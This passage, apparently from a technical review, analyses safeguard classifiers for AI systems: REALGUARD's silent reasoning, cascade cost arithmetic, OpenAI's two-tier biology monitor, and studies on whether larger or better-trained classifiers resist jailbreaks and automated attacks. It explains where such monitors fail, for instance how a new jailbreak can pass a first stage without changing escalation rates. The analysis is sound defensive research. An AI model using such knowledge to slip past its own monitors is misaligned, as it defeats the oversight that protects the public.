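Liu and colleagues' own classifier, REALGUARD, reasons without writing its reasoning out in words. A language model normally converts its last layer's activations into a word, then reads that word as its next input. REALGUARD feeds the activations straight back in instead. Each pass is one step of reasoning, and the model stops after six steps, or earlier if it gives a probability of more than 0.7 that it has finished. Liu and colleagues started from GuardReasoner, which already wrote out its reasoning, and trained it to replace the written reasoning with these steps, one task at a time.

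The 8-billion-parameter version needs 1.6 steps on average. The table compares it with other classifiers by mean F1 score on three tasks: spotting harmful requests, spotting harmful answers, and recognising when the guarded model has refused. The Qwen3Guard scores are for loose mode.

| Classifier | Reasoning before the verdict | Time (milliseconds) | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 269 tokens of text | 792 | 83.95 |
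| REALGUARD-8B | 1.6 silent steps | 57 | 84.91 |
| Label-only version of REALGUARD-8B | none | 68 | 82.95 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | none | 64 | 84.50 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | none | 54 | 84.52 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | none | 33 | 82.98 |

REALGUARD was about fourteen times faster than GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate. The label-only version, which had the same starting point and training settings but learned to give only a label, scored about two points lower. This is the best evidence in the study that the silent reasoning itself helps. However, Qwen3Guard came within half a point of REALGUARD without reasoning at all. Its training data was different, and the choice of data may matter as much as whether the model reasons before answering.

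The results are less favourable on adversarial examples, which matter because people will try to get past a misuse classifier. On 3,095 such examples, the 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD scored 92.6 against GuardReasoner's 93.6, and the 1-billion version scored 89.2 against 92.0. Only the 3-billion version scored higher than GuardReasoner, by less than a tenth of a point. Leaving out written reasoning may therefore have made REALGUARD somewhat worse at catching disguised requests. Liu and colleagues also tested general content such as toxic chat, without long dialogues, so their figures are little evidence of how well it would catch weapons questions spread over many messages.

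A classifier can also decide first and explain afterwards. ThinkGuard-8B gives its label in 38 milliseconds and takes another 1.45 seconds to write an explanation, which the developer can skip except for cases under review. The explanation comes too late to improve the decision, and ThinkGuard had a mean F1 score of only 78.6.

### How a cascade divides the cost

If the first stage of a cascade costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and the escalation rate is f, the average cost per exchange is

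c1 + f × c2

In the two-model cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges to it. The average cost was 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77% of the total, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little, so they replaced the first stage.

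The activation probe that replaced it adds almost no compute, because it uses numbers the guarded model has already computed. With c1 near zero and f at 5.5%, the average compute is 0.055 times that of the second stage alone, down from 0.433 by a factor of 7.9. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction.

They list the cost of each system as a percentage of the last-generation system's cost:

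| System | Cost relative to the last-generation system |
|---|---|
| Last-generation system | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5% |

The drop from 150% to 27.8% is a factor of 5.4, but the cascade accounts for less than half of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer second-stage classifier, together with improvements to the software that runs it, would have cut the cost by a factor of three without the cascade. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 2.3. The published inputs are approximate, and if the first stage cost somewhat more than a third as much as the second, that would explain part of the gap.

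The paper also reports a much larger reduction in compute from using probes. In an experiment on about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, a cascade of a probe and Haiku 4.5 let through fewer attacks than Haiku 4.5 alone and used a hundredth of the compute. By the formula, a hundredfold reduction means escalating about 1% of traffic. In deployment, the probe escalated 5.5%, so the reduction was about eighteenfold. The probe may have escalated more in deployment because its threshold was more cautious or the traffic was more varied than in the experiment.

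### 3.5% and 1% measure different things

The "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's summary and the 23.7% from 2025 are both inference overheads, measured as shares of the cost of running the guarded model. The 3.5% for the probe cascade is a share of the cost of running Anthropic's previous classifiers, so it is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

Even these two figures are for different guarded models, 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1% for Claude Opus 4. If Opus 4 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet, the 2025 classifiers would have added only about 5% to its cost. On that assumption, changes to the classifiers explain only the fall from about 5% to 1%, and the rest comes from choosing a more expensive base model.

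The figures also can't be combined. 3.5% of 4.8% is 0.17%, well below the 1% that Anthropic reports. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind the 1%. It may have measured computation directly, which would include scoring answers as they appear, or it may have rounded up. Either way, the overhead is small enough that a developer could run a second stage that uses much more computation. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, a second-stage classifier that uses as much computation as the guarded model would add about 5.5% to the total.

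### What the first stage clears

The saving depends on most traffic never reaching the second stage. The second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage clears, so a cascade's true-positive rate can't be higher than that of its first stage.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and 20 of them are harmful. The first stage escalates 5.5%, or 55,000 exchanges, including 18 of the harmful ones. The second stage flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it sees and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade stops about 17 of the 20 harmful exchanges and wrongly stops about 550 harmless ones, or 0.055% of the traffic.

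Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and the first stage recognises only 6 of the 20 harmful exchanges. Even a perfect second stage could then stop no more than six. Yet the number of escalated exchanges falls only from 55,000 to 54,988, a change too small to notice amid normal daily variation in traffic. The computing bill and the refusal rate also barely change. When harmful exchanges are this rare, almost everything the first stage escalates is harmless, so the escalation rate can be used to estimate the cascade's computing cost but not how much harm it misses.

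Spot checks would not help much. The developer could send a random 1% of the cleared exchanges to the second stage, which would add about a sixth to the cost of a probe cascade. That sample would contain one of the 14 missed exchanges about once a week. If the second stage also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless exchanges in this sample, reviewers would have to find the missed exchange among more than 600 false alarms. To learn whether the first stage still works, the developer has to test it with exchanges known to be harmful.

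When Cunningham and colleagues built the two-model cascade, they set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the examples in Anthropic's red-teaming collections. This protects against attacks that resemble those examples but doesn't guarantee protection against new ones. Continuous scoring somewhat reduces the risk of missing an attack, because a probe that passes the opening of an answer can still escalate the exchange when a later sentence looks suspicious.

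The other remedy is to lower the threshold, and the added cost depends on the first stage. Doubling the escalation rate from 10% to 20% would raise the cost of the two-model cascade by 23%. Doubling it from 5.5% to 11% would double the cost of the probe cascade, because nearly all of that cost is in the second stage. Even then, the probe cascade would cost about a quarter as much as the original two-model version. A developer with a probe can therefore afford to escalate far more traffic than Anthropic did.

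The first stage partly offsets the risk by screening out some harmless exchanges that the second stage would wrongly stop. In the example, the second stage running alone with the same threshold would catch 19 of the 20 harmful exchanges, but it would also stop 10,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would stop fewer harmless exchanges but miss some of the 19 harmful ones. So at the same false-positive rate, a cascade can catch more harmful exchanges than its second stage could alone, provided the two stages make different mistakes.

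### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that divides the work differently, built for an agent that browses websites and runs programs for the user. The first tier, a fast classifier, decides whether a text concerns biology but doesn't judge whether it is harmful. If the text concerns biology, the second tier, a reasoning model, decides which category in OpenAI's list of biological threats it fits, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system runs on all of the agent's traffic, checking the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

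The first tier only has to recognise that a question is about biology, which is easier than recognising that it is about a weapon. It doesn't have to tell vaccine research from the work of someone enhancing a virus, so a small model is more likely to do the job reliably. The drawback is that every harmless question about biology goes on to the expensive second tier.

OpenAI tested the two tiers separately and reports each tier's recall (the true-positive rate) and precision (the share of flags that were correct).

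| Tier | Task | True-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two rates, 80%, does not estimate how much dangerous content the system catches, because OpenAI tested the two tiers on different kinds of text. It tested the first on automatically labelled text resembling ordinary traffic, with a threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of the biology. It tested the second on a deliberately difficult set, labelled by biology experts, that included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. The monitor would probably do better than 83.8% on typical dangerous requests. The topic classifier's performance on disguised requests is harder to guess, because most of the biology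 in ordinary traffic is not disguised. The 4% of biology it misses could contain almost no dangerous exchanges or a large share of them.

The first tier's figures do allow an estimate of the escalation rate. If a share b of all text concerns biology, the classifier correctly flags 0.96 × b. Only 73.7% of its flags are correct, so it flags 0.96 × b ÷ 0.737, or 1.3 × b, in total. If 5% of the agent's traffic were about biology, the classifier would pass 6.5% of traffic to the second tier. That is close to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe passes on, but OpenAI's second tier writes out its reasoning and so probably uses more compute each time it runs. A topic filter would also save much less compute for a subject that comes up constantly, such as computer code.

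Outside reviewers have questioned how much the 84% proves. *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the agent's refusal training and its monitor as moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may get past them more often than the test sets suggest. OpenAI also uses other measures, such as banning users who keep asking for dangerous material. It assumes that anyone building a weapon would have to question the model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice.

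OpenAI has since combined this design with something closer to Anthropic's. According to a summary of the system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 family of models, by NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, OpenAI kept a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model, and now covers cyberattacks as well as biology. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read their activations while they answer. When these detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to continue.

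A system that pauses only the exchanges it escalates doesn't delay most users. If it escalated 5.5% of exchanges to a check as slow as GuardReasoner-8B, the average delay would be 44 milliseconds, but about 19 in 20 users would wait no longer than usual and the rest would wait about 0.8 seconds longer.

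## Do larger classifiers resist attack better?

Larger classifiers usually resist attack better when size is the only difference between them. Anthropic trained misuse classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreak attempts. A comparison of public guard models seems to show the opposite, largely because those models flag text at very different rates. Experiments with automated attacks on simpler classifiers suggest that size alone doesn't reliably protect a classifier, but that larger classifiers learn to resist an attack from fewer examples.

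### Anthropic's five sizes

Sharma and colleagues built input and output classifiers from five models of different sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same amount of training data and the same training settings for each. When they capped the false-positive rate, the share of jailbreak attempts caught rose consistently with classifier size.

The researchers also compared attempts that used techniques from the training data with attempts that used unfamiliar ones. Larger input classifiers' performance dropped less when the techniques were unfamiliar. This matters more than the overall rise, since attackers keep inventing techniques after a classifier has been trained.

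Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that although the techniques were new to the input classifier, the answers they produced may still have resembled those in the output classifier's training data. They also suggest that the techniques tended to make the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. So the finding that larger classifiers cope better with new attacks holds only for input classifiers.

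Larger classifiers did better in the experiment, but nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much protection doubling the size adds, because the company hasn't published the parameter counts. The attempts also came from a stored collection, so the experiment didn't test attackers who adapt to what each classifier blocks. Finally, the share of attempts caught doesn't distinguish requests missed because of their disguise from requests the classifier would have missed even in plain words.

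### False alarms in chemistry

A better classifier can catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, or catch the same share of attacks with fewer false positives. Sharma and colleagues looked for a drop in false positives in chemistry, where their Haiku-based classifiers had wrongly flagged 26% of the GPQA questions but only 1.5% of the easier MMLU questions.

The researchers suspected that the small classifiers didn't know enough chemistry to tell a difficult legitimate question from a dangerous one. To check, they compared classifiers of different sizes with robustness held at 20%. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets of questions, which supports their explanation. However, 20% is far below the 95% of jailbreak attempts their full system stopped, and false alarms are rarer at such a lenient setting. The comparison therefore can't show how large a classifier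 must be to bring the 26% down to an acceptable level.

The classifiers block ordinary chemistry questions less often than GPQA questions. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added on general traffic. A developer whose classifier blocks legitimate users this often will be tempted to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through. A small classifier's limited knowledge of chemistry can therefore weaken protection even if it detects every real attack at the original threshold.

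### Smaller guard models that scored higher

Young reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, after testing ten public guard models on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. ShieldGemma's accuracy fell from 62.4% with 2 billion parameters to 54.7% with 9 billion, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 59.9% with 1 billion to 48.4% with 8 billion. Young suggests that larger models may memorise patterns from well-known test sets instead of learning features that carry over to new prompts.

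Accuracy is a poor measure here because 64.7% of the prompts were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have beaten all four models. The small Llama Guard scored well partly because it flagged prompts more readily. It wrongly flagged 35.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.7% for the larger one.

A rough calculation can put the models on an equal footing. Suppose that a model's scores for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance d between the curves then measures how well the model separates the two kinds of prompt, whatever its threshold:

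d = Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

The last column of the table gives the share of harmful prompts the model would catch if its threshold were set to flag 5% of harmless ones. That share is Φ(d − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Errors on harmless prompts | Estimated share caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
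| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 57.6% | 35.9% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 21.8% | 2.7% | 31% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 44.9% | 5.7% | 42% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 32.2% | 4.1% | 36% |

For Llama Guard the order reverses, and the larger model catches about twice as much. The smaller ShieldGemma stays ahead, but the margin could be due to chance. These estimates depend on the bell curves and on counting every error on a harmless prompt as a flag. Some of those errors were probably replies with no clear verdict, which Young's method also counts as wrong. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, for instance, caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so more than a third got no clear verdict.

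The wording of the instructions also mattered more than size. Young ran the small ShieldGemma with seven instruction templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a spread more than twice the gap between the two ShieldGemma sizes. Young didn't repeat this test on the larger ShieldGemma or the larger Llama Guard, so the sizes might rank differently if each used its best template.

The two pairs are also limited evidence for a rule about size. Granite Guardian shows the opposite pattern, with 81.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 55.5% for a 5-billion one, though the larger model is also a newer version. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's mean F1 score rose by about 1.5 points between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off.

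### The drop on new prompts

Young wrote 145 of the prompts for the study, so no developer could have trained on them. The guard models did much worse on these than on the 1,300 prompts from public collections.

| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8% | 46.9% |
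| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Young recommends considering smaller models because some of their scores fell less on the new prompts, but a model that starts at 56% can't drop as far as one that starts at 91%. Because 135 of the new prompts were harmful, the scores mostly measure how readily a model flags prompts, and the small Llama Guard flags them very readily. The smaller ShieldGemma started ahead of the larger one but ended up behind it, though by only three prompts.

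The drop is a serious warning about published scores. Developers may have trained their models on the public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder, since Young wrote many of them to sound like ordinary professional requests. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate these causes. Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One example in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a classifier that allows this question has arguably made no mistake.

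### Reward models

A reward model scores how good a chatbot's answer is, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Like a misuse classifier, it reads text and produces a number that someone may try to manipulate. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong public reward model trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers.

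For each of 100 prompts, an automated search edited the worse answers to try to make them outscore the better one. The search ran for up to 512 steps and tried 256 candidates at each step, for a maximum of about 131,000 edited versions. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally harder to fool than the 1-billion and 8-billion versions. Another attack added irrelevant text to a good answer and succeeded if the score went up. This attack succeeded more often against larger models.

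Three models are too few to establish that mid-sized models are the most robust, but they are evidence against robustness rising steadily with size. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none of the three had been trained to resist attacks. When the researchers trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model this way, the average number of steps needed to fool it with simple edits rose from 98 to 276. Edits that read more naturally still succeeded 97% of the time.

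The study also shows that a weak attack can give misleading results. Tamber and colleagues attacked a text-search model before and after similar training, using a small search for attacks and then a large one. The training seemed to help much more when the search was small. Under a longer attack, two classifiers that looked equally strong in a short test may therefore differ greatly, and a difference seen in the short test may shrink.

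### Attack and defence at many sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of sizes, with classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters built from Pythia, a public family of models all trained on the same text. The tasks were mostly easy and had nothing to do with weapons: spotting spam, telling whether a film review was positive, checking whether two passwords matched, or comparing the lengths of two words. In two harder tasks, the classifiers had to pick the more helpful or the less harmful of two chatbot replies.

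The main attack used the classifier's weights to find a short addition to each text that would change its label. The researchers counted only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack, so the results measure resistance to attack separately from accuracy on the task. Anthropic's five-size experiment couldn't separate the two.

Before any training against attacks, the benefit of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in comparing word lengths. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a newer model family from Alibaba, and found smaller differences between sizes and no consistent pattern.

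They then trained the classifiers to resist. In each round of this adversarial training, they:

1. attacked the current version of the classifier to produce 200 new attacked texts;
2. added these to a pool of earlier ones;
3. trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for classifiers of every size. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total. A small classifier could reach the same robustness against this attack with less computation, as long as its developer could produce enough examples.

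The advantage of size was clearer when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers on one form of the attack and tested them on a slightly different one. The large classifiers kept most of their resistance, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. With a more heavily altered form, no size kept its resistance reliably. The first result agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger input classifiers lose less on unfamiliar techniques, but the second suggests that the benefit disappears when an attack is different enough.

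### Who gains when both sides spend more?

Howe and colleagues also asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding as the defender trains for longer. For each size of spam classifier, they plotted the computation spent on adversarial training, D, against the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate, A. On logarithmic scales the points followed roughly straight lines, which corresponds to

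A = k × D^s

The slope s was below 1 at every size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their effort. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the effort an attack takes.

At any given amount of adversarial training, larger classifiers took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues infer that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough classifier will eventually take more computation than defending it. They present this as a possibility, since the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested.

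Part of the shift occurs because every step of the attack runs the classifier, so attacking a larger one takes more computation even if the number of steps stays the same. In Qwen2.5, the number of steps needed was similar across sizes. The extra computation may not help the developer of a hosted chatbot, because the developer, not the attacker, pays to run the classifier. Such an attacker is limited by the number of attempts they can make before the developer notices. The main attack in the study also relied on seeing the classifier's weights, which outsiders normally can't do.

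### The reanalysis of October 2026

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the published Pythia data to test whether the resources needed to make a classifier robust grow faster or slower than the classifier's size. Canale preregistered the study by publicly filing the question, analysis code and decision rule before looking at the results. This makes it harder to pick an analysis afterwards because it gives the most striking answer.

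The reanalysis covers eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale defines the cost as the computation spent on adversarial training until the attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. The success rate has to stay there at the next check, and accuracy on ordinary text must remain within two points of where it began. If N is the number of parameters, the cost is modelled as

cost = a × N^α

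All the Pythia models read the same amount of text in their original training, so the computation for that training grows in proportion to N. An exponent α below 1 therefore means that robustness takes a shrinking share of the total. To allow for uncertainty, Canale set a margin of 0.1 around 1:

- If the whole confidence interval for α is below 0.9, the verdict is that scaling helps.
- If the whole interval is above 1.1, the burden grows faster than the model.
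- If the interval fits between 0.9 and 1.1, the cost keeps pace.
- Any other result is undetermined.

Spam was the main task, with two training runs at each size, and all 16 runs reached the target. The computation needed to reach it grew as N^0.60, where N is the classifier's number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. According to the fitted curve, the largest classifier needed only about 33 times as much computation as the smallest, though it had about 340 times as many parameters. As a share of the computation used in the original training, this was a fall from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The number of training examples needed also fell, roughly as N^−0.42.

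There were eight analyses, covering four tasks and two kinds of adversarial training. Running that many raises the chance of a misleading result, so the intervals below are wider than the one above to account for this.

| Task | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | scaling helps |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | −0.02 to 0.68 | scaling helps |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 | scaling helps |
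| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.93 | undetermined |

The other four analyses used classifiers trained against a weaker attack. No classifier of any size reached the target when tested against the stronger attack, so there was no exponent to estimate. The stronger attack's lowest success rate in each analysis was between 15% and 35%.

The study departed from its registration in one respect. The registered code calculated the wider intervals only for the spam result, and Canale calculated the others afterwards with the same functions. The deviation is minor because it involved no new choice of method.

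A more serious weakness comes from the original experiment. To keep training compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest classifier for 60 rounds and the largest in Canale's analysis for only five. The training attacks grew stronger over the rounds, so small classifiers spent longer on weak attacks. That probably inflated their compute and made size look more helpful than it was. The four smallest classifiers all had the same number of rounds, but they alone give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive. The exponent may also rise with size, though the evidence for this is not statistically significant. If so, the result would be too optimistic for classifiers with more than 2.6 billion parameters.

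### Can the results be reconciled?

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they held different things constant.

| Study | Same training at every size? | False-positive rate held equal? | Attacks | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | yes | yes | stored collection | more attempts caught |
| Young | not controlled | no | stored collection | lower accuracy in two families |
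| Tamber and colleagues | same family, no known training against attacks | does not apply | adapted to each model | no steady trend |
| Howe and colleagues, before adversarial training | yes | no | adapted to each model | depends on the task |
| Howe and colleagues, after adversarial training | number of rounds varied | no | adapted to each model | fewer examples needed |

Thresholds explain much of the conflict between Young's results and Anthropic's. Young used default thresholds. When the false-positive rates are roughly equalised, one of the two cases of a smaller model beating a larger one reverses, and the other becomes doubtful. Young's results are still useful to someone who plans to install a guard model with its default settings, but they are weak evidence about how size affects a classifier's ability to recognise harm.

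Training explains why size helped Anthropic's classifiers but not the reward models. Anthropic's training data included disguised requests, whereas the reward models apparently had no practice against attacks. Within the Pythia family, size did not reliably help before adversarial training, but afterwards larger classifiers had learned more from each example. If that holds for misuse classifiers, five sizes trained on the same number of examples should rank in order of size for robustness, as Anthropic's did. It would also mean that a smaller classifier could match a larger one if it had more or better examples, at least when the task is easy enough for it. Spam detection seems to be easy enough, since even the smallest Pythia classifier was about 98% accurate before any attack, but the false alarms on GPQA suggest that chemistry is not.

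The difference between stored and adaptive attacks is harder to resolve. That would take a red-teaming bounty on misuse classifiers that differ only in size, and nobody has published one. It would also have to be very large. Anthropic's newer systems had about eight high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries. If a larger classifier halved that rate, red-teamers would have to send each classifier about 5.6 million queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. That is more than three times as many queries as all four of Anthropic's systems received together.

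## How far can better training data make up for small size?

With better training data, a small misuse classifier can perform almost as well as a much larger one on attacks that resemble its training examples. The smallest classifiers miss most attacks of a new kind until developers retrain them on examples. Developers pay for training data once, whereas a larger classifier costs more to run on every exchange.

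### From written rules to training examples

To train their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues had language models write examples from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow. The constitution for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemicals, or with getting round the controls on them. It allows harmless chemistry, such as how soap works, and harmless requests on other subjects, such as gardening. It also allows harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to detect only help with chemical weapons.

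The researchers turn the lists into training data in five steps:

1. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests that cover every item on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those requests.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. The researchers vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak styles, often several at once.
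5. They add ordinary requests and answers, collected from outside contractors, as further harmless examples.

The variations keep the original's meaning, so they keep its label. If a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

The output classifier has to judge unfinished answers, so it learns to predict the label of the whole answer at every token. If y is that label and p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens, training minimises

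loss = λ × L_text + Σ_t L(y, p_t)

Here L penalises wrong predictions, L_text penalises the model for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of L_text. When the classifier is in use, a single high score ends the answer, so over the first three-quarters of training the researchers gradually replace p_t with the highest score so far in the answer.

### What each ingredient adds

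Sharma and colleagues tested the quantity and variety of training data separately on classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training on more of the data substantially increased the share of jailbreak attempts caught at a capped false-positive rate. Adding more kinds of variation to the data generally helped too. The classifiers in that experiment trained on only a quarter of the usual amount of text, so variety seems to help even without more text.

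Examples written from the allowed list improved robustness by over 40%, although it's unclear from the paper whether this is in percentage points or relative. Both classifiers in the comparison also trained on the contractors' ordinary requests, so the benefit came from harmless examples chosen to show the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. Removing any one of the three parts of the allowed list made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

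Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch attacks because false alarms limit how low its threshold can be set. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to both a question about soap and a disguised question about a weapon. To allow the soap question, the developer must set the threshold above 0.8, which also allows the weapon question. If training on similar soap questions lowers only the soap question's score, to 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 blocks the weapon question and allows the soap question.

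The starting model also matters. The best results came from a base version of Haiku, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as a chatbot. Starting from the chatbot gave worse results, as did starting from a version further trained to comply with every request. The researchers suggest that a chatbot has already learned a definition of harm that conflicts with the constitution. For instance, it may treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the classifier should block only chemical weapons.

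Both classifiers were more accurate when they completed a sentence with a verdict than when they produced a score directly. The researchers still used the direct score for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

### A trained small model against an instructed large one

Training also let a smaller model outperform a larger one. Sharma and colleagues compared their Haiku-based classifiers with three versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had not been trained for the task. One had only written instructions, one reasoned in words before answering, and one had 32 worked examples in its instructions. The trained Haiku classifiers stopped the most jailbreak attempts, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run.

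In a related experiment, the researchers took examples that the instructed Sonnet had got wrong, half harmful and half harmless, and added them to its instructions. Adding more examples improved its performance, but it still didn't match the trained Haiku classifiers. Each example also lengthens the instructions, which limits how many a developer can add.

These results show that a developer can't make up for a lack of training just by using a larger model, at least when the difference in size is about that between Haiku and Sonnet. With the same training, Sonnet would probably do better than Haiku, since larger classifiers did better in Anthropic's five-size experiment. The instructed Sonnet was also at a disadvantage because it was a chatbot, which is a worse starting point than a base model.

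Anthropic's Haiku-based classifiers beat its larger Sonnet-based prototype in the replay of bounty attacks. The Haiku-based classifiers had more training data, with more kinds of variation and many more harmless examples. On those recorded attacks, better data and training settings therefore more than made up for the smaller model.

### When more data stops helping

Poor examples can make a classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues also generated attacks by giving a language model descriptions of known jailbreak styles and asking for new ones. These examples improved the bounty classifiers, but the researchers left them out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because some of the supposedly harmless examples were close enough to the forbidden categories to blur the boundary the classifiers were meant to learn.

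The researchers recommend keeping a generated attack only if it gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, and removing refusals and off-topic answers. They say controlled experiments don't support all of their advice, so it is better evidence of what worked for one team than of a general rule.

Extra data can also stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues trained their 2026 activation probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges because using more didn't improve it. One possible reason is that a probe has only one weight for each number it takes as input, which leaves little room to learn finer distinctions. If so, no amount of data would bring a probe up to the level of a large classifier. Another possible reason is that the probe needs fewer examples than a separate classifier would, because its inputs are a large model's activations, which already encode the text's meaning.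 The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Copying a larger classifier

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the judgements of a larger one, the teacher. Cunningham and colleagues used it to train their probe, with a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 as the teacher. The teacher gave each exchange a score, which can reflect uncertainty, to replace the yes-or-no label from the original data. The probe performed about as well with either, so in this case the larger model's judgement added little to labels that were already good.

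Distillation is more useful to a developer who has text but no labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public collections, then trained models 10 to 100 times smaller on those labels. The smaller models matched Llama Guard 3 on adversarial prompts, within the margin of error, but did worse on a cleaner set. One of them took about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor.

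The smallest student that generates text wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher. If the researchers tested both models on all 600 harmless prompts they had set aside, the difference is about six prompts, which could easily be chance.

Matching this teacher is also a modest achievement. Llama Guard 3 had the best F1 score of the candidates, but its average over seven categories of harm was only 51.7 out of 100. A student trained on its labels also learns many of its mistakes.

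The method is also weak on serious misuse. Cruz Filho and colleagues found so little public data on weapons that they merged weapons and violence into one category, and they left jailbreak detection out of the project. Rebalancing the categories in training, so that common ones didn't outweigh rare ones, was the only part of their method that proved decisive. A developer who wants to detect weapons questions would probably need to generate examples first, as Anthropic did.

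### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

The smallest text classifiers don't need the graphics processors that run language models. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several on prompts from nine public collections. The simplest, a support vector machine (SVM), counts how often each of about 15,000 words and word pairs appears, gives more weight to the rarer ones and adds up a score. LightGBM uses similar counts but combines many small decision trees. The paper also tested two neural networks trained for the same task, DeBERTa-v3 and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, for comparison.

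In the familiar test, each classifier was trained on prompts from all nine collections and tested on new prompts from the same nine. In the unfamiliar test, it was trained on four collections and tested on the other five. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

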